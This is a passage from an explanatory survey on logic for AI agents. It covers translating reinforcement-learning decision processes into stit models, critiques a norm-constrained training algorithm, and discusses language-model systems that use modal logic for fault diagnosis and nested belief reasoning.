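Some robots learn by trial and error instead of using a language model. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy, the rule that picks its action in each state. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state, and the rewards. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe how to turn such a process into a stit model:

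1. The starting state becomes the first moment of the tree.
2. Each action available there becomes a cell of histories. The action's name can serve as the cell's type.
3. Each state that the action could lead to becomes a later moment, with the same atoms true as in that state. The model keeps the probability of getting there.
4. The same steps apply to each new moment. A state that the robot visits twice becomes two moments, because a moment has only one past.

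Rewards give each history a value, and the best action is the one with the highest expected value. The agent ought to see to it that φ if φ holds when the agent follows the best policy. φ can include a probability, as in "with probability at least 0.9, b reaches the dock without a collision".

This changes what robot a ought to do in the example where robots a and b must open a door together. Without probabilities, a had no obligation to press when opening the door was worth 10 and pressing alone, which jams it, was worth −1. If b presses with probability 0.99, pressing has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1 = 9.89 for a, compared with 0 for not pressing, so a ought to press. But b is now part of a's environment, so the model can't be used to determine what b saw to or whether b is responsible.

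The translation is useful to a tester because it doesn't depend on how the network represents anything. Once the policy has fixed an action for every state, only the transitions are left to chance, and a model checker can compute the probability of a collision. But the tester needs to know all the states and transition probabilities. The larger of Makarova and Abbas's two examples has only six states, while a robot with a camera has far too many to list. The translation also has no operator for what the agent believes or intends.

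Makarova and Abbas use the translation to train agents that obey a norm. The reward represents the agent's mission, such as fast delivery, and the norm limits how the agent may pursue it. Their algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the norm and changes the action in one state at a time. It keeps a change if the reward improves and the probability of satisfying the norm from that state stays above the threshold. They say every policy along the way therefore satisfies the norm.

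As stated, this check appears too weak. Suppose agent b must reach the dock without a collision with probability at least 0.9. It reaches a junction safely with probability 0.95. From there, the slow route is certain to be safe, and the fast one is safe with probability 0.92. The algorithm allows the fast route because 0.92 is above 0.9. But the probability that the whole trip is safe is then 0.95 × 0.92, or about 0.87, which violates the norm. Recomputing the probability from the starting state before accepting each change would prevent this.

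### A model proposes and a logic checks

A designer can give a language model a separate logical component instead of testing whether the model itself obeys a logic. *Agentic System with Modal Logic for Autonomous Diagnostics* (Sulc and Hellert, 2025) describes such a system, built to find faults in a simulated particle accelerator. When a reading looks wrong, a language model picks the likely faulty part from a fixed list, and ordinary code turns its answer into an atom such as "cooling fault reported". The system stores its beliefs in a Kripke model and accepts a new hypothesis only if the hypothesis contradicts none of the experts' rules. It also checks that the parts involved are physically connected.

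The system diagnosed all three test cases correctly. But as the cases are described, the language model's proposals were already right, so the experiments show that the rules accept correct answers, but not that they reject wrong ones.

One rule may not reject a theory that gets the causes backwards, although Sulc and Hellert say it would. The rule is that whenever there is a fault in a klystron (an amplifier that supplies radio-frequency power), there is also a power fault. If both faults have occurred, the rule is satisfied whichever caused the other. To exclude the wrong theory, the designer needs a rule about causes.

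In HopTrace, the system that You and colleagues propose for nested beliefs, a language model reads a story once and records who saw each event and who knew that they saw it. A short program then answers the questions from these records. Without extended reasoning, HopTrace averaged 70.3% on fourth-order questions, against 48.3% for the best prompting method they compared it with. On a sample of 90 questions, the program got every answer right when people supplied correct records but only 73.1% right when the language model wrote them, so the remaining errors came from turning the story into records.

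*Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar method, RecToM, and proves that its belief operator satisfies KD45. To find out what *a* thinks *b* thinks, RecToM works out the story as *a* experienced it and then, within that version, the story as *b* experienced it. Axioms 4 and 5 hold because repeating the step for *a* leaves *a*'s version unchanged. RecToM scored 100% on a selection of Hi-ToM questions with GPT-5.4. In You and colleagues' tests on HopToM, it averaged 54.9% across four other models, about the same as asking those models to reason step by step.

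The proof shows that the method has the right structure, but the method still relies on the language model to determine who could see what, and an error there can produce a consistent set of wrong beliefs. Each version of the story also ends in a single state, and any fact missing from that state counts as false, so every character has a belief about every fact, which KD45 does not require. If b has never heard anything about the door, RecToM's answer is that b believes the door is not blocked, when b has no view.
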